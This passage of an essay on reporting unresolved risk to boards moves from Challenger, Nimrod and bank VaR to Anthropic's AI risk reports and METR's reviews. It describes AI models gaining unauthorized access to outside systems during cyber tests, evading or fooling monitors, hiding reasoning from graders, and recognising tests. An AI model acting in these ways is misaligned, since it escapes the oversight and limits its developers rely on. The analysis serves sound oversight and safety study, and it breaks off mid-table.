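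Banks usually estimated value at risk (VaR) from recent prices, and international rules adopted in 1996 let them use as little as one year of data to calculate their required capital. In the Turner Review of March 2009, Adair Turner, the chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, criticized this practice because a calm year produces a low figure just when risks may be building up. He also found that complex models had made it harder for boards and senior managers to judge risks. In his view, the models had falsely reassured banks that they could ignore plainer warnings, such as the rapid growth of lending.

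An April 2008 UBS report to shareholders, based on an investigation for the Swiss banking regulator, described how the bank lost $18.7 billion on investments linked to American mortgages in 2007. About half of the loss came from "super senior" securities, which would lose money only after other investors had absorbed the first losses. UBS had bought protection on many of these securities, typically covering losses of 2% to 4% of their value. It treated these positions as fully hedged, so they added nothing to its value at risk (VaR). Several internal risk reports subtracted the hedges from the holdings and did not show the holdings at all.

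UBS held about $50 billion of super senior securities and lost about $9 billion on them in 2007. Even if it had hedged all of them against a 4% loss, the protection would have covered only $2 billion.

The inquiries have more evidence about what the figures left out than about how directors interpreted them. The best testimony on how they were interpreted comes from Charles Prince, the former chairman and chief executive of Citigroup, which held about $43 billion of similar securities. He told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it would not have been useful to hear that there was a one in a billion chance of $40 billion going bad, because some such chance exists for everything. That was a reasonable response to such a probability, but nobody had established it. A more useful warning would have been that the bank's safety depended on an untested assumption about these securities.

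A bank could have used its trading record to support the claim "on 99 ordinary trading days out of 100, we will lose less than $100 million." The claim "our hedges cover any plausible loss on mortgage securities" was unresolved. A board that saw this second claim next to the full $50 billion exposure would have had a reason to ask what would happen if house prices fell across the country.

VaR still had legitimate uses, such as comparing trading desks or noticing a sudden change in risk. In March 2008, a group of banking supervisors from several countries reported that firms which avoided the worst losses tended to use several risk measures based on different assumptions. Regulators have since moved their capital rules from VaR to "expected shortfall", the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Expected shortfall reflects how bad the worst days are, but only if the bank's data or scenarios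 include such days.

### Errors in the estimate and errors in the reporting

All four cases involved two kinds of error, which need different remedies:

| Case | Error in the estimate | Error in the reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Managers assumed that a crewed vehicle must be reliable and discounted the record of earlier rockets | The officials who approved the launch did not hear about the O-ring damage or the engineers' objections |
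| Reactor Safety Study | The team used arbitrary averages and too narrow a range | The summary played down the uncertainty and left delayed deaths out of its main comparisons |
| Nimrod | BAE Systems did not properly assess the fire hazard, and the ministry's team then rated it tolerable | BAE Systems did not disclose how many hazards were open or unclassified |
| Value at risk | Banks relied on a few calm years and assumed that partial hedges were complete | Some reports omitted the size of the holdings, and VaR omitted the size of the worst losses |

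An estimate can be wrong even when it is reported honestly. Nobody in 1975 could have reliably calculated the chance of a core melt. A better summary would have told Congress that the figure was uncertain, but it would not have made the figure more accurate. Correcting such an error takes new evidence, which may be years away for a frontier AI model.

A developer can correct an error in the reporting much faster than an error in the estimate, because somebody in the organization already has the missing information. The correction may also lead to a better estimate. If BAE Systems had reported in 2004 that H73 was open, the ministry would have had almost two years to investigate before XV230 caught fire. Boards should therefore insist on complete reporting even when nobody can yet improve the estimates.

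Directors can look for reporting errors without technical knowledge. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, Feynman describes asking several NASA engineers and their manager to each write down the chance that a shuttle's main engines would fail. The engineers put it at around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300, and the manager at 1 in 100,000. A board could likewise ask the staff who tested a model and the executive who presents the results to each estimate the chance of failure and name the claim they trust least. If the answers differ widely, the board should hear from the staff directly before relying on the executive's figure.

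## What published AI risk reports say about unsettled risk

Anthropic has rated the catastrophic risk from misaligned models in four reports since October 2025, and the evaluator METR has reviewed several of them. The wording of the ratings changed little until August 2026:

| Report | Main models covered | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
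| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 update | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

### What "very low" means

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk of "sabotage", meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance, which they were not arguing. Readers could therefore learn from the rating how large Anthropic thought the risk was, but not whether it was acceptable.

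In February, Anthropic explained that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, to mean the most severe harms, and not as laws such as California's define it. It focused on sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. "Very low" therefore describes the risk that a model makes some later disaster more likely, which is harder for a director to picture than the risk of an accident.

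Anthropic's summary table gives no probabilities for its ratings. In the February report, Anthropic would consider this kind of harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Actual use lies between these extremes, and by April Anthropic's staff were giving models more autonomy than before.

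The word "low" has also caused confusion. In the February summary, Anthropic rated three of its four threats "very low", then wrote that risks were "low" for all four. In its review of the pilot, METR called the risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk for Mythos 5 "remains" low, although its April rating had been "very low". Two months later, it announced a change from "very low" to "low", so a director who had read the June document could reasonably have asked what had changed.

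Anthropic's February rating for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which states the risk separately from the confidence in that rating. In August, Anthropic expressed its extra doubt about misalignment by raising the risk level, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. It could have used the clearer February format and written "very low risk, with more uncertainty than before".

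### The April update: two judgments behind one rating

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, comes closer to separating argued risk from compensated risk. Anthropic reasoned that to cause harm, a model has to attempt something harmful and succeed. It assessed the chance of an attempt from evidence about the model's aims, and the chance of success from evidence about monitoring and security.

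Very different cases can lead to the same risk rating. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting serious harm, and 1 in 10 attempts would get past the safeguards. The risk is 1 in 1,000. A second model has the same risk if its chance of an attempt is 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 attempts would get through. If the safeguards stopped working, the risk would rise to 1 in 100 for the first model and 1 in 10 for the second. A board that approved the second model would be relying mostly on the safeguards, but a rating of "very low" would not show this.

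Multiplying the two chances also assumes they are unrelated. Anthropic describes its evidence as often independent, but for both judgments it used tests of a model's ability to hide what it is doing ("covert capabilities"). A model that hides things better than the tests suggest could have passed the alignment assessment despite having bad aims and could also evade monitoring. If half of such a model's attempts got through, the risk in the first case would be 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000.

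Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned released model, but also much more capable than earlier ones. Because of this large jump in capability, it gave less weight to previous models' safety record. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks for this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

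That admission is more useful to a board than "higher than for previous models", which leaves out how much higher. Directors could have asked which errors Anthropic had to fix before it trained the next model, and who would confirm the fixes.

Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the update. One change clarified that its adversarial tests of training-time monitoring had covered only one key component of the full system. This is the same kind of mistake as claiming that a filter covers every user without checking every route. Anthropic listed the correction at the front of the document, where returning readers could find it. Anyone who had already passed the first version to a director would have had to notice the correction and send the new version.

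### How the August report breaks down misalignment risk

The August report has the most explicit argument of the four. Anthropic built it on eight main claims, and the calculation behind them has four steps:

1. Start with all the catastrophic harm expected from misalignment in Mythos 5 and Model 2.
2. Set aside two parts: misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers, and harm that comes about by some route other than eight listed pathways. The pathways include doing deliberately poor safety research, a model copying itself to outside computers, and undermining decisions in major governments.
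3. Divide the rest into three kinds of misalignment: known problems, severe unknown problems that affect the model's behavior almost everywhere ("pervasive"), and severe unknown problems that appear only in certain situations ("context-dependent").
4. For each kind, multiply the chance that it exists by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the chance that the safeguards fail. Then add up the results.

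Anthropic gives verbal ratings for most of these quantities:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Would safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain, since Anthropic has observed examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with the harm | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

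The table shows what kind of assurance supports each part, which the word "low" alone does not. Known misalignment exists, so its risk can be low only if the harm is limited and the safeguards work. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic has little confidence in the safeguards and relies on the argument that the problem is very unlikely to exist. If that argument is wrong, little else would keep the risk low.

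Directors can interpret the verbal ratings very differently. If one director takes "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" to be stopped to mean 60%, the chance of pervasive misalignment that the safeguards fail to stop is 0.01 × 0.4, or 4 in 1,000. Another director who also assumes 60% but takes "very low" to mean 1 in 20 would get 20 in 1,000.

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is not in the table, but much of the argument depends on it. Anthropic repeatedly reasons that because it has seen no sign of severe misalignment, there probably is none. The strength of that inference depends on how likely a severely misaligned model would be to show signs. If assessors start with a 5% probability that a model is severely misaligned and see no signs in months of use, that probability falls to about 0.5% if such a model would have had a 90% chance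 of showing signs in that time. It falls only to 2.6% if the chance was 50%, and to 4.5% if it was 10%.

Anthropic's own list of limitations includes four defeaters. Models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe", which would weaken Claim 1. They may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which would weaken its alignment assessment. Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, which would weaken the argument from earlier models. Some context-dependent problems may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which would weaken Claim 4.

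The report would be easier to use if Anthropic had attached each limitation to the claim it threatens and said whether it had refuted the doubt, shown that it was negligible or left it open. thezvi also lists several process failures that Anthropic disclosed later in the report, including training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Such training matters for Claim 1 because it might teach a model to keep unwelcome thoughts out of the reasoning that monitors read. A director who read only the section on misalignment could miss this connection.

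Claim 7, that the threat modeling is sufficient, is the sideclaim that the list of dangers is complete. Anthropic supports it mainly by saying that it searched carefully and has an argument about each pathway it found. That supports a rating for the eight pathways, but the claim that no others exist is still unresolved.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may well catch gaps in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude models conceal things.

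### What moved the August rating

Anthropic said it made the change from "very low" to "low" because of its "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One outside partner built all the tests involved.

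Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found the fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

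The fourth case happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic had not yet found it when it rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February. The wider search is much better evidence than the first search, although it relies partly on a Claude model to judge the behavior of other Claude models.

The UK AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident of misconduct by Mythos 5 during the institute's own testing, and on September 9 Anthropic was still only planning to assess those transcripts. The claim "we understand how our models misbehave in cybersecurity tests" was therefore unresolved in August. Directors could have understood this much more easily than the difference between "very low" and "low".

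Raising the misalignment rating was defensible, since the incidents showed that models would sometimes do real damage to complete a task and that Anthropic could take months to notice. As The Next Web pointed out, most news stories led with the higher rating, although the same report disclosed that the biological classifiers had failed on the contractor platforms.

### What METR accepted, disputed and could not check

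METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good example of how to report partial agreement. METR judged each main claim separately, on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. It marked problems as "critical" only if they were severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, and it found none.

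METR agreed with the pilot's overall rating and with its claims about all nine pathways. It only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims: that Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the second claim did not rule out simpler bad reasoning, such as noticing a test, which a model might do without writing anything down. METR considered this unlikely to create significant sabotage risk, but it made METR slightly less confident in the conclusion.

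METR also recorded how the review had changed the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final issues were new, so the difference is not the number of issues fixed. METR's most useful suggestion for boards was that Anthropic should identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently, which in a safety case means naming the important defeaters.

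In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted the "very low but not negligible" risk rating for Opus 4.6 but said several subclaims were weak and needed more analysis and experiments. METR was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment, and it had seen minor misbehavior that the assessment missed. It was more confident in the rating because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

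Experience after release is evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. The January break-in did not contradict METR's statement, which was about public use of the finished model. But it does show the weakness of relying on a lack of incidents, because an organization can only count the incidents it has found.

METR (2026) also reported in June on a test of a compensating measure, Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents. A researcher spent weeks inside the company trying to get around the monitoring. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The protection therefore depends on models having to think in places that monitors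 can read. A board should see that condition beside any claim that monitoring compensates for doubts about a model's aims.

METR has been able to check much more in some reviews than in others. For the pilot, it received unredacted drafts, interviewed staff and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its conclusion to depend on, but it could not publish the answers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. The reviewers could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence described, but they could not inspect the underlying data. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

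"METR reviewed it" can therefore describe very different reviews. When executives tell a board about an outside review, they should state what the reviewers saw, what the reviewers asked for and did not get, and whether the company could have blocked publication.

Redactions need similar treatment. For those in the pilot, METR assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, and METR thought they were justified. The only ones material to its assessment concerned differences between successive models, and Anthropic added a partial description of these differences at METR's request. Readers without access to the redacted text could therefore still follow nearly all of the argument.

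### The dispute over AI-accelerated research

Anthropic also assesses whether its models could speed up research so much that society, or the company, loses control of the results. In February it rated this risk "very low", mainly because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research fully. It also cited a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR's review in May found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for AI greatly accelerating research before being able to do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

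The next dispute matched that objection fairly closely. One early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress compared with the rate before AI assistance.

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". A news story carried by Webull reported that Anthropic did not think its models met the threshold for additional safeguards. But the company was less confident than before. It explained that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

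The public version of the August report put the speed-up of Anthropic's research below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

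METR was right about the wording. The public version presented the claim "we are below the threshold" as established, but Anthropic's private wording shows that it had not settled that claim. The public sentence may have been literally true, since a speed-up of 1.97 is below 2, but nobody can measure the speed of AI research to within 0.03.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The August wording made that warning easier to miss, although it did not hide an imminent catastrophe.

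METR published a larger study the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

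Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By simple arithmetic, AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, giving a speed-up of about 1.7 instead of 1.9, which is below the threshold. But developers were already using AI to write code between March 2024 and October 2025, so a comparison with the years before AI assistance could give a higher figure. Given the uncertainties in both directions, the best estimate in November was still about 2, possibly higher or lower.

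Such qualifications are quickly lost in news coverage. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and compared the recent rate with an average over 19 months.

Readers also cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

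Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing details of how to speed up AI research could increase the very risk being assessed. It also gave METR far more access than METR had for earlier reviews. Still, the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration, and passes on a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Directors should ask for the unredacted study, since they are not competitors and do not need a subpoena to get it.

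On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Mowshowitz quotes an earlier, stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Which of the two explanations is correct may make little difference to the safeguards Anthropic must now adopt, but it matters a lot for judging the August report. The threshold covers expected acceleration, so directors should find out when Anthropic's staff first expected acceleration to exceed a factor of 2. If they already expected this in August, the company should have reported the threshold as met then.

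### What directors should have been told at each date

It would be unfair to judge these reports by facts that emerged later. The statements below use only what Anthropic's staff knew, or could readily have checked, at the time:

| Date | What directors should have been told |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | METR only mostly agrees with two of our three general claims. Most of our evidence dates from before August 20. We are not claiming that the risk is acceptable. |
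| February 2026 | Our rating for automated research relies partly on a small staff survey. We have not assessed a large speed-up that stops short of full automation. |
| April 2026 | We found errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable for a stronger model. We tested only one part of our training-time monitoring against deliberate evasion. |
| August 2026 | Our estimated research speed-up is just under the threshold and may be over it, so the claim that we are below it is unresolved. We raised the misalignment rating because we are less certain, and we have not yet reviewed the UK institute's transcripts. |
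| November 2026 | We now treat the research threshold as met. METR thinks our July models may already have crossed it. This is when we began to expect it, and this is what our policy now requires. |

The cut-off date in the first row comes from the full pilot report, which focused on evidence up to August 20 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic published the report more than two months later. Any periodic report will be somewhat out of date, but the delay matters more when a developer replaces its best model every few months.

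Anthropic's board receives the company's Risk Reports directly, so its directors may have seen some of these facts. In August, for instance, anyone with the private version could have read that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible, though this appeared in only one sentence of a very long report.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle unsettled risk differently from Anthropic, because their main labels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied, while Anthropic's ratings describe the risk that remains afterwards.

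OpenAI can place a model in a higher danger category because of an unresolved claim. In July 2025, for example, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Giving unresolved claims practical consequences is an advantage over rewording a risk rating.

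However, the category does not show why a model is in it. One model may be there because it showed a dangerous ability in tests, and another because its tests were inconclusive. Directors should know which reason applies, since better tests could move the second model to a lower category but probably not the first.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model can reach before a critical capability level. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. This gives readers a middle category between "safe" and "dangerous". An alert does not necessarily mean that a claim is unresolved, because further tests may already have shown that the model falls short of the critical level.

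| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the main label describe? | Risk after safeguards | Capability before safeguards | Capability before safeguards |
| How does doubt affect it? | It can raise the rating or add a qualifying phrase | It can put a model in a higher category | Tests can trigger an alert below the critical level |
| Can a reader tell argued from compensated risk? | Only by reading the underlying argument | Partly: releasing a model in a high category means relying on safeguards | Partly, for the same reason |

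OpenAI and Google DeepMind do better on the third row. If a company releases a model that it classes as dangerous, a director knows at once that safety depends on the safeguards and can ask for evidence that they work. When Anthropic rates the risk "low", the director first has to find out whether that is because the model lacks dangerous capabilities or because safeguards contain them. But a capability label alone does not tell the director how much risk remains, which Anthropic at least tries to estimate.

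A board would learn more if one evaluator asked every company the same questions. METR has tried this once, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Outsiders can therefore check more of the report's reasoning than they can for the November study of Anthropic. But the assessment period ended on March 16, months before Anthropic disclosed Model 2 or OpenAI classed a model as "Critical", so directors cannot rely on the report for the models their staff use now.

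## Wording, charts and checks of directors' understanding

A board can receive every fact it needs and still misread the judgment based on those facts. In early 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his most senior military officers, to assess a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. On February 3, they answered that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April and were defeated within days.

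Friedman (2019) describes in *War and Chance* how differently people had read "fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant it as a warning, like a C grade, and later said the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled reading it the same way. The commandant of the Marine Corps thought it meant the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed it. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop where the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people to put a number on the phrase. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice what the chiefs had meant.

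A number would have corrected Kennedy's impression of the odds, but he also needed to know what the odds depended on. The chiefs had written that ultimate success would require a sizable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They knew about the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports. In safety-case terms, the claim "enough Cubans will rise up" was unresolved, and the chiefs should have said so in the same sentence as "fair chance".

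### How readers interpret "unlikely"

Even people who write an estimate together can disagree about what it means. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviews of the research suggest that each person interprets such words fairly consistently, but that interpretations vary widely between people. A director who misreads such a word therefore has no reason to suspect it until somebody asks for a number.

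The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, tries to solve this problem by defining its terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the definitions on members of the public in 24 countries and collected almost 11,000 responses. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group could consult the panel's table of definitions, while the other saw the numerical range beside the word every time. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that fell within the panel's range:

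| Term | Panel's meaning | Matching estimates, table available | Matching estimates, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

Readers interpreted every probability term as closer to 50% than intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. When the intended numerical range was printed with the terms, twice as many estimates for the two most extreme terms fell within it, but about two-thirds still fell outside.

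The scale itself causes part of the problem. Its ranges overlap, so "likely" officially includes everything that is "very likely", and its extreme terms stand for more extreme probabilities than most people mean by them. Budescu recommends ranges that don't overlap and that match ordinary usage.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) used the US intelligence agencies' scale, whose ranges do not overlap one another. They randomly assigned 924 people, more than half of them Australians, to one of four formats. Each person gave a lowest, highest and best estimate for each statement, and the researchers measured how much the range from lowest to highest overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the agencies mean 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

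| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the reader points at the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link to the table opened it, so a glossary at the back of a risk report will not do much good. Of the four terms tested, "unlikely" had the lowest overlap. Best estimates for it averaged 29%, and their standard deviation was about 21 points, compared with 13 points for "likely".

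A report may not need words to express probability. In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that numbers, with or without words, communicated probabilities better than words alone.

None of these experiments tested directors, and most of the probabilities they used were much larger than those in a catastrophic risk report. The climate panel's lowest term covers everything below 1%, but a decision about a frontier model may depend on whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Official scales also differ. A 58% chance is "likely" on the US intelligence agencies' scale, but not on the climate, food safety or NATO scales compared in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

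A developer has to define its own terms and give the numerical range each time it uses them. Anthropic does not do this for "very low" and "low". "Low (between 1 and 10 in 10,000 over the next year)" would be clear. Using the same denominator for every probability also helps, because most people can compare 2 in 10,000 with 50 in 10,000 faster than 1 in 5,000 with 1 in 200.

Kent wanted analysts to use the word "possible" only when nobody could defend any probability range, and never to attach an adjective to it. "Unresolved" serves the same purpose in a safety case.

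### Why writers still prefer words

Kent drew up a table that assigned percentages to words expressing likelihood. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues objected that the table made the language falsely precise, and he dropped the idea of printing it in every estimate. Their concern was reasonable, but a range expresses imprecision at least as well as a vague word.

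Writers can also have a less respectable reason for choosing words over numbers. In two experiments, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*) found that people use words strategically when they want to persuade. One of the experiments had academic researchers describe results to government policymakers. An executive who thinks a filter has a 60% chance of holding can truthfully write that it will "probably" hold and let the directors assume 80%.

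Verbal probabilities also convey implicit recommendations more clearly than numbers do, as Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help as when told its benefit was "quite uncertain", although a separate group gave the two phrases the same probability. Executives may recommend a release, but they should do so openly, in a separate sentence from the estimate.

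### Charts for executives

Barrett and colleagues (2025) recommend giving executives a single diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. A short text would explain the diagram and define terms such as "unacceptable risk". Agreement counts as high only if the reviewers have different incentives, so a developer could not get a high rating by polling its own staff.

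Separate ratings are better than an average, because an average can hide a weak argument behind strong evidence elsewhere. But the diagram would not show a director which claim is unresolved. A small tree of the main claims, each labelled with its status, would show this.

Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the chance of harm instead of the chance of safety. They cite medical research in which patients were more willing to accept a drug when told it had a 90% chance of causing no side effects. This is good evidence that framing changes decisions, but it does not show which frame gives people a more accurate impression. A developer can avoid choosing by giving both figures: "The filter missed 3 of 300 attacks and blocked 297."

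They also suggest a curve showing how likely each size of loss is. This is more informative than "a 10% risk of a loss", but they acknowledge their own analysis could not produce one. Few developers could do better for catastrophic harm, and a smooth curve drawn from guesses would look as if it were based on data.

The case for these charts comes from general research on risk communication. Barrett and colleagues did not test their diagram on executives, and they recommend randomized trials in which the designers do not help collect the feedback. A developer could start by showing two versions of a report to 20 managers from other departments and asking each which claims are unresolved. That is too few people to detect a subtle difference between the versions, but enough to reveal a chart that most readers misunderstand.

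### The faults of colored risk matrices

Many boards already use a risk matrix like the US military's, whose squares are colored from green to red to show how serious a hazard is. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described the main mathematical faults of these matrices in 2008.

A risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the top severity band starts at $100 million, and hazards in that band are yellow if their likelihood is below 10% and red if it is higher. A 9% chance of losing $1 billion is then yellow, while an 11% chance of losing $110 million is red. The yellow hazard's expected loss is $90 million, more than seven times the red hazard's, which is about $12 million. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when rarer hazards are also more severe, which is the usual pattern with catastrophes.

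The top severity band also has no upper limit, so the military's matrix gives the same severity rating to an accident that kills one worker and an epidemic that kills a million people. Staff can also change a color by splitting a hazard into separate entries. In the example above, a 20% chance of a severe loss is red, but if staff list ten separate routes to that loss, each with a 2% chance, all ten are yellow.

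The worst fault of a risk matrix for unresolved claims is that a team's guess looks the same as a hazard that engineers have measured for years. If a board insists on a matrix, staff should draw a bar across every square that the evidence allows and label it "unresolved".

Color can also confuse readers. Red marks the largest risks in a matrix, but *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* describes a traffic-light scheme in which red marks the greatest uncertainty. About one man in 12 has trouble telling red from green.

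Risk matrices are still a quick way to decide who has to sign off on a familiar hazard. They should not be used to rank catastrophic risks or to show that such a risk is acceptable.

### Testing whether a decision-maker understands

A director can read a clear report and still not understand it. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their understanding. A good safety case is also weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system, because developers now work under great time pressure and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent.

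Under the proposal, the decision-maker prepares a personal understanding statement. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make this decision", which others can challenge like any claim in a safety case. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. The last topic matters because a board could understand the other three and still answer the wrong question. For example, it might debate whether to release a model in March or June without considering a release to vetted users only.

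For each topic, the decision-maker has to show five abilities:

| Ability | What the person should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence |
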